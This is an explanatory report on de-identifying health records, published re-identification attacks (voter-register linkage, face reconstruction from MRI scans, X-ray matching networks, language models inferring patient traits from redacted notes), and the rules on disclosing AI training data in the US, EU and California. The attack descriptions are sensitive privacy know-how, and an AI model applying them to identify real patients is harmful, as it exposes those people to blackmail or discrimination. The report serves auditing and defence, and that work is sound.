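A hospital that wants to keep more detail, such as exact dates, can use Expert Determination, in which someone with suitable statistical experience judges whether the expected recipient could identify anyone. The expert doesn't need a particular degree.

The expert first considers how stable, distinctive and widely available each detail is. A birth date never changes and appears in public registers, whereas a blood glucose result changes from day to day and is rarely public. The same data may be riskier to share in a state where those registers are easier to get. HHS notes that the voter register is free in North Carolina but costs over $15,000 in Wisconsin.

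The expert then proposes changes, applies those the hospital accepts, and measures the risk again. The usual changes are deleting a value, making it coarser, or replacing it with a slightly different one. One common target is k-anonymity, meaning that every record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an attacker could know. HHS illustrates it with four patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. After the expert removes sex, drops the last digit of the ZIP code and reduces age to "under 30" or "over 30," each patient matches one other, so k is 2.

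The process ends when the risk is "very small." The expert must document the methods and results, and the hospital must show them to HHS on request. But HHS doesn't set a number for "very small" or a minimum k, so two competent experts could disagree about the same file. Other authorities do use numbers. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy commissioner, or about a one in eleven chance of picking the right person.

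An auditor should also check the limits of an expert's finding. It concerns an anticipated recipient, so a finding about a university laboratory is weak evidence about the risk if a company with far more data to match against the file later obtains it. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public data change, although HIPAA does not require one.

### Early re-identifications

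The best-known failure dates from the 1990s, before HIPAA's privacy rules. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records that omitted names but included birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter register for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the governor, William Weld, whose collapse at a public event had been in the news. Six voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. According to *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Sweeney's work directly influenced the design of Safe Harbor, which would have removed most of the details that identified Weld.

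In August 2016, Australia's health department published online the medical and pharmaceutical claims of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, going back to 1984. It had encrypted the patient and doctor numbers and shifted the dates by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague soon worked out how to reverse the encryption of the doctor numbers, and the department withdrew the data. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), they showed that a year of birth and the approximate dates of a few childbirths or operations were often enough to find a patient without breaking any encryption. They found unique records that matched public information about seven prominent Australians, including members of parliament and a footballer.

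Since the release covered only a tenth of the population, a unique match could have belonged to someone else with a similar history. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye addressed this defence in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets* (2019), using a statistical model of how likely a match in a partial dataset is to be correct. They estimated that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes. Few attackers know 15 such facts about a stranger, though data brokers may. The result mainly shows that releasing only a sample gives much less protection than it seems to.

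Hospital data released by US states had similar weaknesses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on discharge records from Washington State, which listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no names or addresses. News stories about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them to a single record each.

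### Scans

Safe Harbor covers photographs of the full face "and any comparable images," but a medical scan can identify someone without looking like a photograph. An MRI scan of the head records the surface of the face along with the brain. In 2019, Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed faces from the scans of 84 volunteers and gave them to face-recognition software together with photographs of the same people. The software's first choice was correct for 70 of the 84, though a search through millions of faces would be harder. Researchers can blur or remove the face before they share a scan, but this can damage nearby data.

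Chest X-rays can also help re-identify patients. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to decide whether two chest X-rays showed the same patient, using a public collection of about 112,000 images. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 and often correctly matched X-rays taken years apart. The network doesn't produce names, but someone with a named X-ray, such as a former employer's medical department, could use the network to find that person's other X-rays in a public dataset and read the attached diagnoses.

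Hiding part of an image may not be enough either. *Pediatric Clinical Images Without Consent* (Bujek, 2026) describes a medical professional in Poland who in 2023 recognised childhood photographs of himself in teaching materials. The photographs, some with only the eyes hidden, had appeared in more than 40 textbook editions and reprints. Nobody could find a record of consent. Poland's Patient Rights Ombudsman ruled against continued circulation of the images in August 2025, but they were still accessible in 2026. Developers who scrape medical images from public teaching sites could easily collect pictures like these, with no warning attached.

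### Clinical notes and language models

Notes are harder to de-identify than tables, because identifiers can appear anywhere in the text and doctors use local shorthand. Palacios and colleagues tested several systems on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built tools caught 76% and 80% of them. The tool that caught 76% normally uses a list of each patient's real details, which the researchers withheld, so it would do better in practice. The language model with the best overall score caught 96%, which left 211 identifiers in the text, about two per note.

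Many of the misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers described such terms in the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61 it had missed.

The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, and all 49 were genuine identifiers. Developers of de-identification tools usually measure accuracy against human annotations, so a tool with a reported accuracy of 99% may have missed the same identifiers as the annotators.

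Even if every identifier were removed, the remaining text would contain clues about the patient. Jiang and colleagues used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital system. They trained a small language model to guess six facts from what was left: the patient's sex, borough and insurance type, whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. It got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the borough, it scored an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 on the original notes. Predicting the borough from diagnoses alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, slightly better than chance.

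In the second step, the researchers searched a complete list of the hospital's patients for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, they chose the right person 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common values. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, at the higher rate, about 170 people would be correctly identified in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV.

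That figure comes from a test in which the attacker holds a full patient list, which in practice suggests an insider or someone with stolen data. Even then, the attacker is wrong more than 99 times in 100 and can't tell which guesses are right. On the other hand, the researchers used a 2018 model design that is tiny by today's standards, and they gave the attacker no social media posts or news stories to narrow down the candidates. A patient with a rare disease and an unusual hobby is at much greater risk than the average suggests.

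In an earlier test, *DIRI* (2024), researchers masked everything that existing tools detected, and a system based on language models still matched 9% of patients to the right entry in a database of several thousand. A smaller pool makes guessing easier, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The system learned by itself to combine partial clues.

Hospitals could run attacks like these before releasing any data. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a method in which a simulated attacker produces a shortlist of candidates for each note, with a statistical guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the true patient is on it. If a note's shortlist has only three people on it, the hospital can redact more or withhold the note. A record of such tests would be far more informative to an auditor than a statement that the hospital removed 18 types of identifier.

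### UK Biobank in 2026

UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on half a million British volunteers and shares it, without names, with approved researchers around the world. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that some of these researchers had accidentally published parts of the data along with their code. Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

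To test whether de-identified UK Biobank data could identify anyone, a reporter searched it for a volunteer's records. The volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of one major operation were enough to find her hospital records, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

UK Biobank's chief executive disputed that this showed a failure. Collins (2026), in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, told participants there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. He argued that an attacker would need specific matching information from another source, which the volunteer had supplied herself. That is true, but a colleague, a former spouse or a reader of local news might know a person's birth month and the date of a serious operation. Rocher and Morley point out that the UK's data regulator treats data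 as personal if someone could re-identify it with public sources and ordinary investigative techniques, whatever the holder calls it.

A month later, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 people. It traced the listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had done the same. Since 2024, most researchers had been able to work on the data only inside UK Biobank's cloud platform, but nothing checked the files they took out. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, though its account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it.

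UK Biobank closed the platform until it could check outgoing files. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen access in stages, with stricter vetting of researchers and their institutions. Its oversight committee also wants to remove as many as possible of the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024, and to audit whether completed projects deleted theirs.

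A developer could have trained a model on any of these copies. The files contain no names, and nothing in them would show that the supplier had no right to share them.

### How large is the everyday risk?

Some specialists think demonstrations like these have led people to overestimate the danger. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 published attacks. On average they identified about a quarter of the records, but only two targeted data de-identified to an existing standard. One of those two involved health data, and its success rate was 0.013%. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, has made a related objection to the Weld case. The voter register left out many of the city's adults, so a single match did not prove that Weld was the only person who fitted, and the identification relied heavily on press coverage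 of his collapse.

As the critics say, a re-identification demonstration usually starts with a favourable target or an attacker who already knows a lot. But the review is 15 years old and most of the attacks it covers used tables, so we can't infer from it what current language models could do with thousands of pages of notes.

There is also little real-world evidence about re-identification. UK Biobank has no evidence that anyone has been identified against their will, but someone who identified a patient to blackmail them or deny them insurance would have no reason to publish the result. UK Biobank's oversight committee concluded that research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and proposed to commission more, with attention to the next generation of AI models.

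Much of the disagreement is about which risk to measure. The critics mostly average the risk over everyone in a dataset, and that average is probably low when de-identification is good. The demonstrations mostly show the risk to someone the attacker has already chosen, which can be high for a public figure or a patient with a rare disease. A regulator deciding whether a whole dataset is safe to release will naturally look at the average, but that doesn't protect the few patients who are easy to identify.

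### The I-MED inquiry

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has applied these ideas to AI training. I-MED, the country's largest radiology network, gave scans and reports to Annalise.ai, a company it had set up with the AI developer Harrison.ai, to train software that helps radiologists read images. After press reports in September 2024, the OAIC made preliminary inquiries and published its findings in July 2025.

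Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED shared just under 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of reports. It did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that the data was no longer personal information, so the privacy rules on notice and consent did not apply.

I-MED had replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes, shifted dates, grouped unusual values, and used text-recognition software to find and remove writing on the scans. Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on. Annalise.ai reported a "very small number" of cases in which personal information had not been removed, and the companies deleted or de-identified that material. The regulator's staff looked at samples and found nothing that identified a patient.

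The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the risk of re-identification was low enough and closed the inquiry. She added that this was not an endorsement of I-MED and that she could still open an investigation.

The conclusion seems reasonable under Australian law, where the test is whether identifying someone is practical in the circumstances. But it depends partly on the contract. The same files might count as personal information if held by a company that had made no promises. The evidence was also limited, since the companies supplied the samples and the OAIC's published report gives no exact number of failures. Even one failure per million studies would affect up to 30 patients. The OAIC also does not mention any test of whether someone could match the scans to other images of the same patients, as Packhäuser and colleagues had done.

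### Does a leaking model break the "no actual knowledge" condition?

Tonekaboni and colleagues raise a legal question about models that reproduce patient information, and it is still open. HHS guidance suggests how the question might be answered, though it does not discuss models.

Whether a model's output shows that a note failed to meet Safe Harbor depends first on what the model reproduces. If it prints a patient's name and telephone number from a supposedly de-identified note, then someone failed to remove a listed identifier, and the note probably never met Safe Harbor, whatever the hospital knew. The actual-knowledge condition matters more when the model reproduces details that the list allows but that could let a reader recognise the patient, such as the course of a very rare illness.

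The actual knowledge condition concerns what the hospital knows, and a developer may find a leak in its own testing and never mention it. HHS says that a hospital has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients. A letter from an auditor with the model's output and the name of the patient it describes would presumably have the same effect. A paper about leaks at another hospital would not, since HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

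The law is least clear when a hospital learns of a leak years after it released the records. In a similar situation under Expert Determination, when an expert's certificate expires, HHS says that data already released has not necessarily lost its protection, but that the hospital needs an expert to look again at future releases. By analogy, a leak might prevent the hospital from sending the developer next month's records under Safe Harbor without making last year's release unlawful. A court could see it differently, especially if the hospital had ignored earlier warnings.

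Under this condition, a hospital that tests whether its notes are traceable may gain the knowledge that disqualifies them, while one that never tests can keep releasing notes in good faith. Morgan Lewis advises organisations to assess the risk anyway and document their method. An auditor should treat the absence of any test as a gap in the evidence.

### What the label does to an audit

Labeling records "de-identified" can end the duty to record permission. HHS requires no data use agreement under either de-identification method, and once the records are outside HIPAA, nobody has to note who received them or why. After two or three sales, the current holder's only documentation may be the word "de-identified" in a contract.

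An auditor who asks whether patients agreed to the use of their de-identified data will often be told that they didn't need to. That is essentially what happened in the I-MED inquiry, where the regulator never had to decide whether the patients' permission would have covered AI training. The auditor can then only audit the de-identification itself, including whom the expert expected to receive the data and what went wrong afterwards. For European data, the auditor must do this separately for each recipient.

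Contracts can keep de-identified data traceable where the law doesn't. Researchers using UK Biobank data had signed an agreement, so when the listings appeared, UK Biobank could name the projects, the institutions and the terms they had broken. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) conclude from this case, in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, that oversight has to continue after an institution grants access, with logs of what users do and someone accountable for what happens to the data later. Most hospitals that release de-identified records have no such oversight.

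De-identification also makes it harder to find a patient's record and withdraw it. HIPAA partly solves this by letting a hospital put a code on each de-identified record to re-identify the patient later, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key to itself. If a patient withdraws, the hospital can look up the code and send it to the developer, which deletes the matching record without learning whose it was.

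This works only if the hospital assigned codes and kept the key, and if the developer kept the codes when it cleaned the data and merged it with other sources. HIPAA requires none of that. The auditor cannot have the key, so the hospital has to do the matching or supervise it. A hospital that destroys its key protects patients better against re-identification, but it can no longer honour a withdrawal.

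Because scans are biometric, a patient who has a copy of their own chest X-ray could, in principle, use a network like the one Packhäuser and colleagues built to look for their other X-rays in a training set, even if nobody has a key linking the images to patients. Even a low error rate could produce many false matches among several hundred thousand images, so a person would have to confirm each match. The larger obstacle is contractual. MIMIC, for example, bans users from trying to identify anyone, with no exception for a patient who asks.

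## What must developers disclose about training data, and who checks it?

Once HIPAA no longer protects records, the developer may be the only party that still knows where they came from. How much it must document, and for whom, depends on the kind of product it sells. In the US, one office certifies hospital record software, another agency reviews medical devices, and neither oversees some note-writing tools. The EU has a single AI law, but its main duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

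Nearly all of these rules are about safety and fairness. Regulators want to know who was in the training data because a model trained on few patients from a group may perform poorly for that group. They rarely ask whether the company was allowed to use the records.

### The 31 fields in US record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US use certified products, so few vendors can compete without it.

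In January 2024 ONC published HTI-1, a rule on tools that learn from data to predict or recommend something. From January 2025, a company that supplied such a tool as part of its certified software had to fill in 31 "source attributes," also known as a model card or nutrition label. The rule covered sepsis alerts, readmission scores, models that look for tumours on images, and many language models that draft clinical notes.

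In a guide for developers, ONC (2024) lists all 31. Four of them describe the training data:

- "Exclusion and inclusion criteria that influenced the training data set"
- whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth or similar details as inputs
- how well the data represents the groups that those details define
- "Description of relevance of training data to intended deployed setting"

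Two more give the tool's accuracy and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data.

None of the 31 fields covers consent, legal basis, licences or data use agreements, and none identifies the hospitals that supplied the training records. One field does cover the source of any outside data later used to test the tool, so a vendor might have to disclose where it tested a sepsis alert without ever disclosing where the training data came from.

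The inclusion criteria still help an auditor somewhat. If a vendor wrote that it had trained on adults in intensive care, a children's hospital could be fairly sure its records were not used, while an adult hospital would learn only that its records might have been.

HTI-1 came closest to addressing permission in its risk management rules. These required vendors to have policies on how they acquired, managed and used data, and to publish a summary at a public link. ONC let each company decide how much detail to include, so a vendor could probably have met the summary requirement with a sentence or two saying it had a data policy.

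Each hospital chose a limited group of its own users who could open the 31 fields. Vendors did not have to make the fields public, so patients and any other hospital whose records the vendor might have used could not see them. No one inspected the data. A vendor attested to its certification body that it met the requirements, and ONC had no test tool, test procedure or testing requirement for them. The certification body had to review the public risk summary before it issued a certificate.

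The rule also had a large gap. If a hospital bought a tool from a company other than its record software vendor and displayed the results in that software, the software had to provide the 31 fields, but neither company had to fill them in. For older models taken from the medical literature, such as the APACHE IV score for intensive care, a vendor could state that the training data details were unavailable and that nobody could recreate them.

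### HTI-5 and the end of the model card

ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the 60 criteria in ONC's health IT certification programme and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC had originally proposed to cut 34.

One of the revisions removes the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that vendors will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or apply the risk management practices. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

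ONC had set out four reasons in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice (2026) quoted and answered in a comment letter that February:

- **Nobody reads them.** ONC wrote that most clinicians lack the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed a single doctor, nurse or administrator opening a source attribute. California replied that hospitals had told its investigators the opposite.
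- **The expected benefits have not appeared.** ONC pointed to the lack of published research showing that the fields had helped hospitals choose or use AI. California answered that this was no reason to give up on transparency when so many providers wanted it.
- **The burden is uneven.** Other companies that sell similar tools to hospitals don't have to produce model cards. California called this regulating by the "lowest common denominator."
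- **Removing the burden will help innovation.** California argued that hospitals adopt AI more readily when they trust it, and that ONC had considered only the developers' side.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. The fields had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and researchers would have had little chance to count who opened them, because any record would be in hospitals' systems. ONC made the point more modestly in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the device regulator and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

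A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the information was mainly for the committees that decide whether to buy a tool and the staff who check on it afterwards, not for a doctor on a night shift. Evidence from California supports this. In August 2022, the state's attorney general began asking hospitals about the decision tools they bought. Many said that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was behind "proprietary walls."

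Vendors were happier with the rule, and their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed it in general terms while still studying the details. HHS expects the rule's changes to save $1.55 billion in total, of which the model card accounts for only part.

ONC's third reason seems the best one. A disclosure rule that covers the record vendor's sepsis alert but exempts a competitor's puts the vendor at a disadvantage and informs the hospital about only one of the tools. Extending the duty to competitors would have addressed this, but ONC's certification programme reaches only companies that make record software. ONC's appeal to other regulators is less convincing. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use race, sex, age and similar details as inputs, but it doesn't cover where the training records came from. The device regulator doesn't review many of the tools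 that HTI-1 covered.

The direct loss for a provenance audit is small, because none of the 31 fields covered permission. The auditor does lose the inclusion criteria and the public statement on how a company acquires data. Without that statement, it is harder to show later that a company broke its own policy.

### Medical devices and the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as programs that look for strokes or fractures on scans. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company argues that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA staff read the submission in confidence, and the public gets a short summary.

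The FDA gives its fullest account of what companies should tell it about training data in a draft guidance document from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency listed a final version among its priorities for fiscal year 2026. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, only makes recommendations, and a company may satisfy the agency in some other way.

The section on data management covers both training and test data. The FDA wants companies to explain how they collected the data, which patients they included, how they cleaned, labelled and stored the records, and how closely the patients resemble the device's intended U.S. patients. Companies should also show that they kept the training and test data separate. If one patient's scans end up in both, the test results will look better than they should.

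That last recommendation could help an auditor more than the rest. To show that no patient or hospital appears on both sides, a company needs a table that links every record to a site and a coded patient. An auditor could use that table to check which hospitals' records the company used and, if the hospital had kept the key to its patient codes, to look for withdrawn patients.

None of these items concerns the consent, licence or contract behind the training records. The FDA's consent rules for clinical studies cover the people who take part in studies that test a device. A company that submits results from a US study must state that the investigators followed the rules on informed consent and ethics review, or explain why they did not. It could therefore submit complete paperwork for 300 test patients without mentioning how it got permission to use 300,000 training records.

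The draft also encourages companies to use a model card. The FDA can request more information and inspect a manufacturer's premises, but reviewers normally work from the company's description of its training set and do not examine the underlying records.

Generative AI complicates this because the company selling the device has often built it on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA's background paper for a November 2024 advisory meeting noted that a device maker may have little information about the data behind a model it did not train. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care and asked for comments on its "unique risks." The discussion paper does not create any duties for developers. If the FDA eventually lets companies make up for missing information with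 extra testing of the finished device, that could be reasonable for safety, but it would not show where the data came from.

Many clinical tools never go through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from FDA oversight if, among other conditions, the software does not analyse medical images and lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that only drafts notes generally falls outside FDA oversight too. HTI-1 was the main federal rule requiring record vendors to disclose anything about the training data of the note-writing models they supply, and from 28 December no federal rule will require it.

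### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if the device needs approval from a notified body, as most diagnostic software does. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that member states authorise to assess products before manufacturers can put the CE mark on them and sell them.

Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer's data management practices must cover, among other things, the origin of the data and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection." No US rule has an equivalent. A developer that trained on chest X-rays would have to record that hospitals took them to treat patients, and so acknowledge that training was a secondary use.

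The technical documentation listed in an annex to the Act must describe the training datasets, including their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. The developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the product goes on sale. The developer must also sign a declaration of conformity, which must state that the system complies with the GDPR if it processes personal data. The paperwork therefore addresses permission to use personal data through a one-line statement by the developer, and the Act leaves the detailed requirements to data protection law.

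The Act also gives outsiders unusual access. Where relevant, a notified body must get full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires and remotely if necessary. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have a similar right to the data.

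It is uncertain how much notified bodies will use their access to training data. They judge whether products meet the Act's requirements, and the manufacturers pay them. An assessor who examines a training set will probably look for missing patient groups and bad labels, and would need a separate reason to ask a hospital for the matching consent forms. In some cases the manufacturer may no longer have the data. A developer that trains a model under the future European Health Data Space will have no copy of the records, so the assessor would have to get access from the public body that runs the secure processing environment.

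These duties have also been postponed. The Act was originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment separate from the similarly named proposals to change the GDPR, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one applies to medical devices.

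Devices already on sale when the duties begin will largely be exempt, because the Act applies to an older high-risk system only if the manufacturer significantly changes its design. An X-ray reader that a company launches in 2027 and does not significantly redesign may never need an Article 10 file.

In December 2025, as part of a revision of the device rules, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead introduce the requirements later, through acts under the device rules. Manufacturers had complained of two overlapping sets of paperwork. If the change goes through, those acts will determine how much of the notified bodies' right to see the training data remains.

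Until 2028, notified bodies assess AI devices under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which has no rules specific to training data. It requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The AI Act's public database won't fill this gap, because it covers only the uses that the Act lists by name. The US requires less in the file that developers submit, but outsiders can read a 510(k) summary for almost every cleared product.

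### Public summaries for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content, following a template from the Commission. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement with fines since August 2026.

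The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material scraped from the web, data from the developer's own users, and synthetic data. Developers must name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped web domains. Private datasets that are not publicly known need only a general description, so a collection of licensed hospital notes could appear as "medical text from a commercial partner." Lawmakers had copyright holders mainly in mind, and developers do not have to state the consent or legal basis for any health data.

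The duty mostly does not apply to fine-tuning. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on its own duties only if, as a rule of thumb, it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A vendor that adapts a large model for discharge summaries will use far less. Patient records are most likely to enter a clinical language model during fine-tuning. Article 10 will cover the vendor's data from 2028 if the finished product is a medical device, but if the product only writes notes, the Act will probably not require the vendor to account for that data, publicly or privately.

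### California's AB 2013

California requires more disclosure about generative AI than the federal government does. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 2013, has required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It must include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data were collected, and whether they include personal information. The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes the system, filling a gap in the EU's rules.

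The law covers systems for use by members of the public, and its definition of the public excludes "a hospital's medical staff member," so it covers a chatbot that gives health advice to consumers but seems not to cover the same model sold as a tool for hospital doctors. The answer on personal information may also mislead readers, because California's definition of the term leaves out de-identified data. A developer could truthfully answer "no" about millions of de-identified patient notes, though it would still have to list where it got them, which is more than HTI-1 required.

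| Rules | What the developer writes down | Who reads it | Does anyone open the training data? | Is permission covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, US record software (ends 28 December 2026) | 31 fields, four of them describing the training data; a summary of risk practices | Chosen staff at the hospital; the public for the summary | No | No, apart from a general policy on acquiring data |
| FDA review of devices | Collection, cleaning, labelling, representativeness, separation from test data | FDA reviewers; the public for a short summary | Not normally | Only for clinical studies |
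| EU AI Act, medical devices (from August 2028) | Origin, original purpose, selection, labelling, cleaning | Notified body and national authorities | They have a right to, where their task requires it | The original purpose, and a declaration that the system complies with the GDPR |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Public summary by type of source | Anyone | Not routinely | No |
| California AB 2013 | Sources or owners, size, dates, whether bought or licensed | Anyone | No | Partly, through the question on licences |

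### What companies actually publish

Several teams have counted what companies disclose in the FDA's public summaries. The largest recent count, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), covered 1,012 devices and scored each summary out of 17 for the facts it reported about the model and its data. The average was 3.3. About 7% of the summaries gave the source of the training data and about 9% gave its size, while about a quarter gave the source of the test data.

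In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at 691 devices and found no training sample size for 368 (53%) and no demographic information for 660 (96%).

These counts conflict. Lin's team found a training size for 323 devices, but the other study found one for only about 95 of a larger group that should include most of the same products. The larger study did find more demographic information, with some for about 24% of devices compared with less than 5% in Lin's study. Newer devices in the larger study may explain part of the difference in demographics, but they can't explain the difference in training size. A more likely cause is that many summaries give a number of images without making clear whether the company used them for training or testing, so two careful readers can code the same sentence differently.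 The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but both teams agree that a reader usually cannot find out whose records trained a device.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) similarly assessed 14 CE-marked radiology products, and theirs is one of the few studies to cover permission to use the data. They searched company websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions, giving a full point for a complete answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6% and 61% of the maximum, with a median of 29%. Documentation of the training data was among the largest gaps, and companies rarely documented consent or compliance with the GDPR. The sample is small and covers a single specialty, but European law has not since required device makers to publish more.

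All three studies measured what the public can see. A company that publishes nothing about its training data may have given a regulator a thorough account, may have excellent records that nobody has asked for, or may not know where its data came from. The counts would be the same in each case.

### What a hospital can demand by contract

With the federal model card gone, a US hospital that wants information about training data will have to ask for it when it buys. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again at every model update. That would preserve what HTI-1 provided and extend it to vendors the rule never reached. A hospital that copied the list and stopped there would still learn nothing about permission, so it should add terms such as these:

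- a list of the data sources for every layer of training, including the base model and any fine-tuning, with the type of permission for each source and the date it was granted
- a promise that the vendor had the right to use the data in this way, and compensation for the hospital if that turns out to be false
- prompt notice if a source withdraws, a regulator opens an inquiry or somebody disputes the vendor's rights
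- the right to send an independent auditor, who may read the vendor's agreements in confidence and test the model
- a duty to keep the training records and a set of held-out records, so that later tests are possible
- a ban on training on the buyer's own patients' records without separate written agreement

The audit right matters most because without it a hospital must rely on the vendor's word, as the California hospitals did. It is also the term vendors are most likely to resist. A large hospital group can insist on it, but a rural hospital buying a standard product probably can't. Shared forms would help smaller buyers. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has developed a model card, and the California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems were using it in 2025. In Europe, where many hospitals are public bodies, a group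 supported by the Commission published model clauses in March 2025 for buying AI, including terms on data governance and rights over the datasets.

A vendor that built its product on a general-purpose model may know no more about the model's training data than the hospital does. If the vendor makes promises about the data anyway, it accepts the financial risk and the hospital has somebody to sue, but the hospital still won't know whose records were used. European buyers have more reason to press for facts, because under the EDPB's opinion an authority may ask what checks they made.

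### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. Assembling and labelling medical data is expensive, and a competitor who learned which hospitals supplied it could approach the same hospitals. Contracts with those hospitals often contain confidentiality clauses. Developers can't publish the records themselves, and even a detailed description of a small dataset might help someone identify a patient with a rare disease.

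In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, claiming among other things that the sources and sizes of its datasets and how it cleaned them were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them amounted to taking its property. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

Regulators have usually responded by limiting the detail they require. ONC told vendors that their public risk summaries could leave out code, model tuning and how they had selected individual input variables. The Commission similarly allowed general descriptions of private datasets. This seems fair for the mixture of data, the filters and the tuning that make one model better than another. It is less justified for the fact that a hospital shared its patients' records under an agreement of a certain date, because a competitor gains little from knowing that and patients have a strong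 interest in it.

Confidentiality is a reason to restrict who sees the information, not to leave it unrecorded. Companies already give the FDA trade secrets, and the law forbids the agency to release them. The EU's notified bodies and authorities have similar duties. An auditor could accept such a duty in writing, read the unredacted agreements, and report only whether each source's terms allowed the training.

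Small developers have a stronger complaint about cost. Tracing the permission behind a dataset that has passed through three companies may take a lawyer weeks, and a start-up with one product cannot spread that expense across many products as a large vendor can. The work costs much less if every holder, starting with the first, passes the paperwork on with the data.

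## Can tests on a model show that one patient's record was used in training?

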